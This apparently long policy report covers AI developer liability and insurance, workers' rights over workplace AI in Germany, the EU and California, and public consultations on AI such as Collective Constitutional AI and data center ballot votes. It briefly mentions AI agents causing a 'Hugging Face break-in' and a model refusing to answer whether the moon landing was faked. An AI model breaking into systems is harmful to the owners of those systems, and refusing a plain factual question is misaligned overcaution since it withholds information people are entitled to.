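Insurers worry more about one AI failure causing many losses at once than about a single expensive mistake. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Car insurers can use the premiums of drivers who have no accident to pay for those who do, but that doesn't work when thousands of customers rely on the same model and it fails for all of them together.

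AI developers' own insurance is small compared with the harm they could cause. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. In the example, the safeguard would cut the fair premium on a $300 million policy by only $2.4 million a year. Some startups now test AI agents and insure those that pass, but their policies are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

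A law that required $15 billion of cover today could therefore amount to a ban, except for companies rich enough to insure themselves. Supporters might welcome that, arguing that nobody should impose a risk on the public that no insurer will accept at any price. But insurers also refuse risks just because they lack the loss records to calculate a premium, so their refusal is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

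### Shared pools, as in nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the public money with an industry pool. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeded that, Congress would decide whether to pay more.

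The pool makes victims much more likely to be paid, but it does little to deter an individual company. If an operator faced the odds in the example, a safeguard would save it about $4 million a year on its private premium and $1.3 million in expected contributions to the pool. Operators have stronger incentives to prevent accidents, since a serious one would cost them the reactor and federal inspectors can shut the plant down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since each could suffer from another's mistake.

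An AI pool would have far fewer members. If six developers each promised $2 billion, they could cover less than a quarter of a $50 billion disaster. The government would have to guarantee much of the rest, and taxpayers would subsidize the risk unless the government charged a realistic premium. But six companies with $2 billion each at stake would have a strong interest in one another's safety and enough technical skill to judge it.

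Nuclear law is also a precedent for making one party pay, so that victims don't have to work out which company in a supply chain is responsible. But it holds the plant's operator liable and largely protects the company that designed the reactor, whereas the ARCH Act holds the developer liable and exempts the deployer. Holding the developer liable makes sense where the developer controls the danger, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen, but less sense where the danger depends mostly on how a hospital or power company uses the model.

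### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer or pool to cover, and might leave no working courts to sue in. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for those risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. The court would add punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger disaster that could have happened.

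Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer could never pay for the disaster itself. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident with $50 million in damage. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive payment at release is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has the right financial incentive to prevent the disaster before it happens.

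This treatment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The direct damage was limited, but more capable agents might have done much worse. Under ordinary compensation, OpenAI would pay only for the harm its agents actually did.

There are three serious difficulties with the proposal:

- A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred. Two juries could differ by a factor of a hundred, and so could two experts.
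- A developer might fix whatever causes small accidents and leave the larger danger in place, or try to hide the small accidents. Weil would set the damages higher where the precautions that prevent the small accident also reduce the larger risk.
- The catastrophe might come first, without a smaller accident to punish.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them available without proof of either. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld a punitive award of $10 million on actual damages of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. An award based on a method set by statute for calculating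 potential harm would have a better chance of being upheld than one improvised by a jury.

Insurance would strengthen Weil's proposal, because a company that cannot pay $50 billion may not be able to pay $1 billion in punitive damages either. Many states, including California, forbid insurers from covering punitive damages, so lawmakers would need to make an exception. They would also need to cap the awards at an amount insurers could cover.

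### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The current federal bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, which leaves the AI LEAD Act without its main Democratic sponsor.

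Some Republicans besides Hawley favor new liability rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). President Trump could veto any of these bills, and his administration says existing law is enough. Yet Bessent's statement that creators should be liable for what they build fits the CLAIM Act better than it fits existing law.

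## Workers' say over AI at work

Most employees first see a new AI system after their employer has chosen and paid for it. Germany, the European Union and American unions have each given workers some influence, and California has added a law that covers workers whether or not they have a union.

| | German works councils | EU Platform Work Directive | Hollywood writers' contract | California's SB 947 |
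|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | Technology that can monitor staff | Software that monitors people working through an app or makes decisions about them | A studio's use of generative AI, or a license to train AI on scripts | Firing or discipline that relies mainly on an automated system |
| What workers learn | The employer's plans, with help from an outside expert | How the software works, and written reasons for serious decisions | Whether material a studio hands them came from AI, and which training licenses it has sold | That the system played the main part, and which of their data it used |
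| Whether they can block a decision | Yes, until the two sides agree or a committee rules | No | A writer can refuse to use AI, but the union cannot stop a license | No |
| What happens in a dispute | A committee with a neutral chair decides | The company reviews its decision, then a regulator or court can step in | Arbitration, or a strike once the contract expires | The labor commissioner or a prosecutor can act |

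### When a German employer needs consent

In Germany, a works council is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. It is legally separate from a union, and employees can set one up in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. It has codetermination rights over matters including working hours, vacation policy and monitoring software, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

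The most important of these rights for AI is in section 87 of Gesetze im Internet's *Works Constitution Act*. It covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court reads this broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) concludes that the right applies to most software.

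Suppose a private hospital in Munich buys the record-summarizing software from the earlier example. The software logs which doctor opened each summary and for how long. Managers could use those logs to find slow doctors, so the hospital needs the council's consent, even if the managers have no interest in the logs. The council might agree on condition that the hospital deletes the logs after 30 days and never uses them in performance reviews.

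If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose a neutral chair or have a labor court appoint one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The result binds both sides, and the employer pays the committee's costs. If the hospital switched the software on without waiting, the council could ask a court to stop it.

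The council can therefore delay the software and change the terms of its use, but the committee can approve it over the council's objections. The council's veto also covers only monitoring, not the quality of the summaries. If doctors feared that the summaries would leave out allergies, section 90 would require the hospital to tell the council about its plans in good time and discuss those fears, but the hospital could then go ahead. The council might still use its veto over the logs to negotiate for an allergy check.

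A works council also cannot stop an employer from replacing people with AI. But in a company with more than 20 employees, it can demand negotiations over a major change and force the employer to soften the effects on workers, usually with severance pay.

Members of a works council are ordinary employees, and few of them know how to assess a language model. Before 2021, councils could hire outside experts at the employer's expense, but they often had to argue about whether they needed one. Since then, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee, so an employer can stall by disputing either.

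### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

A medical technology company let its staff use ChatGPT at work through private accounts, at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. Its works council had not agreed to this and asked the Hamburg Labor Court for an injunction to ban the tools, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

The council lost in January 2024. Bird & Bird explain that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser, and the company could not look into their private accounts. The court also rejected the council's claims based on its rights over workplace conduct and health protection, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*.

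The ruling shows that German law protects workers from surveillance by AI better than from its other effects. ChatGPT might change what technical writers do, or lead managers to decide they need half as many, without giving the employer any data about them. If the company had bought business accounts that recorded each person's questions, the council would probably have won.

This gives employers an incentive to rely on private accounts, which avoid the works council but put company documents on services the company does not control. A medical technology firm has good reasons to want business accounts, and most large employers will probably need the council's consent eventually. The case was an urgent application to a lower court, so other courts may decide differently.

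### Rights for people who work through apps

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, where software assigns jobs, sets pay and can block workers from the app. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates that software. It also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise.

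Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, note that apps have spread from deliveries into health and care work. A nurse in Milan might book her hospital shifts through one. If her rating dropped and the platform wanted to close her account, the directive would require several steps:

1. A human being would have to make the decision.
2. The platform would have to give her written reasons by the day the decision took effect.
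3. If she asked for a review, the platform would have to answer within two weeks.
4. If the decision had violated her rights, the platform would have to correct it within another two weeks or compensate her.

She could also find out beforehand what data the software collects and which factors matter most. The platform could not process data about her emotional state or her private conversations. These rights apply to self-employed workers as well as employees.

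Reviews of this kind could prevent many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. But reviews don't protect workers if the reviewer approves every decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. To prevent this, the directive requires that reviewers have the training and authority to overrule the software, and it protects them from punishment for doing so.

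Workers' collective rights are weaker. A platform must consult their representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one, and must involve them in a review of the system's effects at least every two years. If it has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay for an expert the representatives choose, as long as the cost is proportionate. German works councils have a similar right to an expert, but they can also hold up a system, which these representatives cannot do. The duty to consult covers only workers who count as employees, so a platform avoids it if it persuades a court that its couriers are self-employed.

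### Four countries met the deadline

EU members had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. Of the other 23 members, Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already meet parts of the directive. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to start in January 2027. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

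As with the product liability rules, people in countries that missed the deadline generally cannot yet use the directive against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine those governments, but this can take years. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

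Workers in the late countries still have some protection. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. But regulators took up that case after the drivers had lost their income, whereas the directive would have given them reasons and a review when they were fired.

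In Germany, many food couriers work for subcontractors rather than for the platform whose software directs them, so their legal employer may know little about the algorithm. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, thinks requiring platforms to employ couriers directly would help, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) agree in *Employees without Employers*. The federal government is considering such a rule, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

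### What Hollywood's writers won

American workers have no works councils, so they mostly gain influence over AI through union contracts. Employers must bargain with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions, but neither side has to agree. If talks fail, the employer can usually impose its last offer and the workers can strike.

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) published with annotations, prevents studios from treating AI as a writer. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated script to rewrite, but it must disclose where the script came from and cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require them to.

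These terms do not ban AI, but they remove one of the main financial reasons for using it, since a studio that generates a first draft with AI must still pay the writer who fixes it as if no draft existed. The contract also required studios to meet with the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of AI.

The 2023 contract left open whether studios could sell scripts as training data for AI. The new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, only partly settles this. The WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026) requires a studio to tell the union in writing when it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and to meet to discuss the license if asked. The meeting will cover payment to writers, "if any."

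The notice rule has several gaps. It applies when an unaffiliated company pays a studio to use its scripts to train a system that the public can use. A studio would not have to give notice under this clause if it trained a private model on its own scripts or licensed them to a sister company. When the rule applies, the union learns of the deal after the studio has made it, and the union cannot veto it. Writers can raise the information in the next round of bargaining, but that may be four years away.

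The WGA (2026) announced that union members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. They were also voting on a rescue of their health fund, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms.

Other Hollywood unions negotiated different protections in 2026. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes a process that requires producers to bargain when they want an AI-generated performer in a role a human would otherwise play. Directors won an employer-funded training program. Each union protected what its members sell, whether scripts, likenesses or control over the footage. Few other workers could win similar terms by shutting down an industry for five months.

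### California's law on automated firing

Workers lost their guaranteed seat on California's proposed audit commission in 2026. But Governor Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions backed, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The unions had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president.

One of them was the "No Robo Bosses" Act, SB 947. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 7 covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and firing, and would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems. According to HR Dive, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools."

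The new law is narrower. From July 1, 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline anyone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). An employer that cannot corroborate the result may not use it. The employer must give the worker a notice when it announces the decision, and the worker can ask for a description of the data the system used.

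Such a law could help Nicolle Pillion, a worker in Johnson's report who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Under the law, if an employer wanted to discipline someone mainly because of a low empathy score, a manager would have to look for other evidence, perhaps by listening to the calls. If the calls showed that the employee was kind but hoarse, the manager would have to drop the matter.

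The word "primarily" is the weak point, because an employer could claim that the score was only one factor among several, as New York employers can to avoid bias audits of their hiring software. The worker would then get no notice and might never learn that software was involved. An earlier version would have let workers and their representatives sue (California Legislature, *SB 947*), but the final law leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The civil penalty is only $500, but the commissioner can also seek a fired worker's reinstatement, which is a stronger deterrent.

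SB 947 protects individual workers after their employer has installed the software, but gives them no part in choosing it. A companion law, SB 951, also gives workers no say, only information. When AI is wholly or substantially responsible for a mass layoff, the employer will have to say so in the advance notice California already requires, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

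### Evidence on adoption, pay and productivity

Researchers have not yet shown how a right to be consulted changes the way employers introduce today's AI systems. The closest evidence comes from earlier digital technology, and it is mixed.

Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, combined a survey of German workplaces with employment records and found that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than similar ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology, perhaps because machines could take over the jobs people most wanted to give up. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that, overall, those with employee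 representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics.

Neither result proves that the representatives caused the difference. Workplaces with a council differ from those without one in ways a survey can miss, such as the quality of their managers. The same problem affects an OECD survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 companies in manufacturing and finance, published in 2023. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions, but this may be because good employers are more likely to consult.

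Changes in the law provide better comparisons. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older companies had to keep them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Those with worker directors had more capital, such as machinery and buildings, although many economists had expected worker representation to discourage investment. There was no sign that these companies paid higher wages.

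In 1991, Finland gave workers the right to seats in the management of companies with at least 150 employees. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below that size before and after the reform. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved slightly at most. Productivity rose a little. Consultation over AI would be closer to the workplace consultation that a 2008 law extended to smaller companies, and that law had similarly small effects.

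These studies are good evidence that giving workers a voice does not ruin companies, but they offer little evidence that it transforms jobs. This may be because the laws gave workers little real power, since a third of the seats can't outvote the other two-thirds. A German council's veto over monitoring gives workers more power, but the studies did not isolate its effects.

Experiments on direct participation have found larger benefits. In the 1940s Lester Coch and John French studied 46 workers at a Virginia pajama factory that was changing how they did their jobs. Managers announced the change to one group without involving it in the planning, and 17% of its members quit within 40 days while output stayed low. Two groups in which everyone helped plan the change were soon producing about 14% more than before, and nobody quit. The groups were very small and did different tasks, so the exact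 figures are unreliable.

Wu and Paluck (2022), in *Having a Voice in Your Group*, ran a much larger randomized trial with 65 work groups at a Chinese factory. Groups that spent 20 minutes a week discussing their work and goals, instead of listening to a supervisor, became about 10% more productive. Both experiments suggest that employers gain when workers help decide how to do a job. But both times managers invited the discussion and kept the final decision, so the results are weaker evidence of what happens when a law forces an unwilling employer to negotiate.

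### Workers without a council or a union

Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, but those that do tend to be large, so councils represent around 40% of private-sector employees. In the United States, unions represent only about 6% to 7% of private-sector workers. A right that depends on having representatives doesn't help most workers, and those left out often have the least bargaining power.

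Legislation can fill part of this gap. SB 947 applies to public and private employers of every size, and workers do not need a union to benefit. A union contract may waive the bill's protections if it does so expressly and provides certain alternatives. But a statute is unlikely to cover the terms the writers negotiated on credit and rewriting, because they are too specific to one trade. Legislation and union contracts work better together, since the law can set a minimum for everyone and contracts can settle the details.

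Giving a say to the people who help build AI systems is even harder. In 2023 *Time* reported that an outsourcing company in Kenya had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. Works councils at German companies that use the resulting model do not represent these workers, and neither do American unions. The EU directive would help only people who do such work through a platform while in the EU. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, which could eventually cover more of them, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

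### Employers' objections

Employers complain most about delay. Luther, a German law firm, argues that some works councils obstruct software on principle and exercise their rights "solely for the sake of co-determination." If the summarizing software would save the Munich hospital €50,000 a month, a six-month dispute would cost it €300,000. The delay would be worth that if the doctors used the time to find that the software misses allergies, but not if the dispute was about whether to keep the logs for 30 days or 60.

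The objection is fair where a council can hold up harmless software for months. Lawmakers could meet it by setting firm deadlines for the conciliation committee or by letting employers run a limited trial while talks continue. A council that first hears about a system a week before launch has little choice but to block it, so employers can also avoid some of the delay by approaching the council before they sign a contract with the vendor, when changes are still easy to make.

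California's Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* complained that the bill regulates "low-risk applications." Its definition of an automated system is very broad and could include ordinary attendance software. But the bill requires a human check only when an employer relies on the software to discipline or fire someone, and losing a job is a serious harm to the worker. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center argues that employers have so far faced "literally no rules of the road." That overstates it, since California's discrimination rules already cover automated decisions, but nothing required a manager to check whether the software was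 right.

In practice, employers often cannot explain the systems they use. The Munich hospital bought its software from a vendor that rents a model from a developer. If the works council asks why the summaries leave out some allergies, the hospital may not know, and the council's expert can examine only what the hospital can obtain. Uber can answer questions about its own software more easily, so the EU's transparency rules suit platforms better than ordinary employers.

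SB 947 partly avoids this problem, because a manager can check whether an employee missed three shifts without understanding how the software flagged her. For systems that affect everyone's work, the employer has to get the information from the vendor and has the most leverage before buying. A hospital could refuse to sign unless the vendor supplied its test results and let the council's expert try the software on old records. The doctors and nurses would be good judges of the results, since they know which omissions could kill a patient.

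## Citizens' say over AI

Works councils and union contracts help people whose workplaces use AI, but not the patients whose records it summarizes or the families living next to the data centers that run it. Companies and governments have consulted such people in several ways, and in November 2026 some American towns let them decide.

| | Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Swiss assembly, 2025 | Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | US local votes, November 3, 2026 |
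|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | 447 people | Voters in 41 local contests |
| How they were chosen | A survey company's sample, matched to the population | A weighted lottery among 177 volunteers | Random text messages, then selection to match the population | Anyone eligible who voted |
| Question | What rules should a chatbot follow? | What should the country do about AI? | How should large platforms use AI to keep information trustworthy? | Should the town ban, limit or allow data centers? |
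| What was adopted | 95 ideas in an experimental model, and at least one principle in a commercial one | No count available | Parts of an anti-fraud law, with no official count | 27 measures against data centers, 25 of them binding |

The organizers' reports on the three consultations do not include the consultations' costs. As a rough guide, France's citizens' convention on climate, which brought 150 people together for seven sessions in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. The Swiss assembly was much smaller and shorter.

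### Chatbot rules from the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution," a written set of principles. Its staff chose the early principles, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public for principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as probably the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

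A survey company recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though not race. The researchers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on one another's proposed rules. They had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

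The researchers chose among these statements by scoring each one for agreement across two groups, which Polis had formed from participants with different voting patterns. The score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the score was 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The cutoff was 0.723, so that statement would have failed despite having a majority in both groups. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed.

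*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the project promising but objects that it amounts to majority rule. The scoring method requires more than a majority, since even 85% support in both groups would have fallen just short. But it protects only people who vote as a bloc. Deaf users, for example, might be spread across both groups and lose every vote that mattered mainly to them.

The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly." During training, the model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the model learned to give answers like those picked. The researchers trained a second model the same way with Anthropic's own principles, so any difference between the two came from the principles.

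About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The two models scored almost equally on tests of general knowledge and math, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

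On political survey questions, the public's model matched the opinions of both conservative and liberal Americans slightly less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to take a side more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their opinions.

Nobody had directly tested whether the model followed its new rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The participants also never discussed the rules with one another or saw examples of what a rule would do.

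Anthropic used little of this in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and without a public vote.

Meta and OpenAI have also run their own exercises, in which they chose the questions and were not bound by the answers. Meta held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond, and changed some of its published rules as a result.

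### A Swiss assembly that chose its own topics

In November 2025, 40 people spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to give up four days. They then chose participants from these volunteers by lottery, weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

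The weighting corrected some of the bias from relying on volunteers. University-educated people made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right were still slightly underrepresented.

The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, picked five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI companies and users follow ethical standards. The proposal for an audit body is one sentence long, so it does not specify who would pay the auditors or what they could see.

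No authority had promised to respond. The organizers call the proposals "a working basis" for further debate, and the participants wrote that they hoped the proposals would be well received.

Ireland has tried a narrower version, in which a patients' organization convened 24 people between September and December 2024 to consider AI in health care (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). They made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and insisted that AI should always work alongside humans. A similar panel could consider what patients should be told about the record-summarizing software and when a doctor must read the full record.

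### Taiwan's assembly and its anti-fraud law

Taiwan's assembly had government backing. In early 2024, officials sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. Researchers then selected respondents to form a group that resembled the population in gender, age and region. The assembly met online on the afternoon of March 23, with 447 people in 44 small groups and software managing their speaking time. Participants also questioned a panel of experts.

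The group was less representative of the public than its size suggests. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, about 88% of those surveyed had at least a college degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organizers had aimed to match the national figure of about 54%.

Participants rated a list of policies before and after the discussion. Afterward, about 90% wanted platforms to require labels on AI-generated content, and 86% wanted substantial fines for platforms that harmed the integrity of information by misusing AI. About 85% agreed that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for trustworthy information, but 86% agreed that the government should. Because participants could agree with both, their answers did not settle the main question the ministry had asked.

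Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on May 9, 47 days after the assembly. The legislature passed it in July. The law requires online advertisements to identify who commissioned and paid for them and to disclose any deepfakes, according to a guide by the legal publisher Chambers. A platform that does not deal with a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice can be fined up to NT$25 million (about $780,000), the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

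Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the assembly, presents it as a clear success, saying that three of the participants' ideas became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025. The legislature took almost four months, not two. The ministry's report says only that the bill was in line with the public's feedback. It lists 17 policy statements that participants rated, and none mentions fraud or advertising. The law partly matches two of the statements, on labels and fines.

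If the figure is right, scams fell after police work, other measures and a law that the assembly may have influenced. Taiwan had already increased the penalties for deepfake fraud in May 2023, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023). In August 2025, Premier Cho Jung-tai told lawmakers that the public was unlikely to be satisfied with the government's progress against fraud, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He was speaking about fraud in general, so both he and Tang could be right.

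### Towns that voted on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They favored limiting data centers in 40 of those votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

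| What voters approved | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, often only on large sites | 12 |
| Six-month pause | 3 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers that seek tax breaks | 1 |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 |

A binding vote can still come too late to stop a project. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis was already building one that would need 250 megawatts, and it sued the city nine days after the vote, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). Prologis argues that the city had approved the project under the old rules and that the company has spent more than $42 million. If the court agrees, the ban will stop future data centers but not the one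 that prompted it.

States can also overrule towns. After San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, a state senator promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), few states are likely to override local bans, because data centers are so unpopular.

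These votes determine what a company may build on a piece of land, but not how a developer trains a model, whether an outsider tests it, or whether a hospital uses it. If Trenton keeps Prologis out, another town may let it in, and the record-summarizing software will still miss just as many allergies. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become more expensive for everybody, including developers of harmless or useful systems.

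The results are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably vote against a noisy data center that might raise her electricity bill.

Grove City, Ohio, may have the most flexible of the new rules. Developers there must now get voters' approval for any project that covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule gives a company a reason to offer residents better terms before each vote, much as a German employer has to negotiate with its works council over monitoring software.

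### Who sets the question

Researchers who ask the public for rules for an AI can exclude some of the answers. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no way to report anything. That was sensible in 2023. AI agents can now send email, so they could report illegal activity, but the participants' rules do not cover whether they should.

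Taiwan's organizers chose four questions and drafted the policy options. The Swiss participants picked their own issues, but their hosts had influence. A professor from the EPFL center that organized the assembly gave expert presentations on the first two days. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This doesn't prove that the hosts steered the group. In a survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, though a host with no stake in the outcome would have avoided the doubt about its influence.

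American ballot measures give residents more control over data centers. Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 data center measures in a September count cited in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Officials can still resist. In Trenton, Ohio, residents collected more than twice the signatures they needed to put a data center ban to voters, but the council refused to place it on the ballot until the state's supreme court ordered it to (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*).

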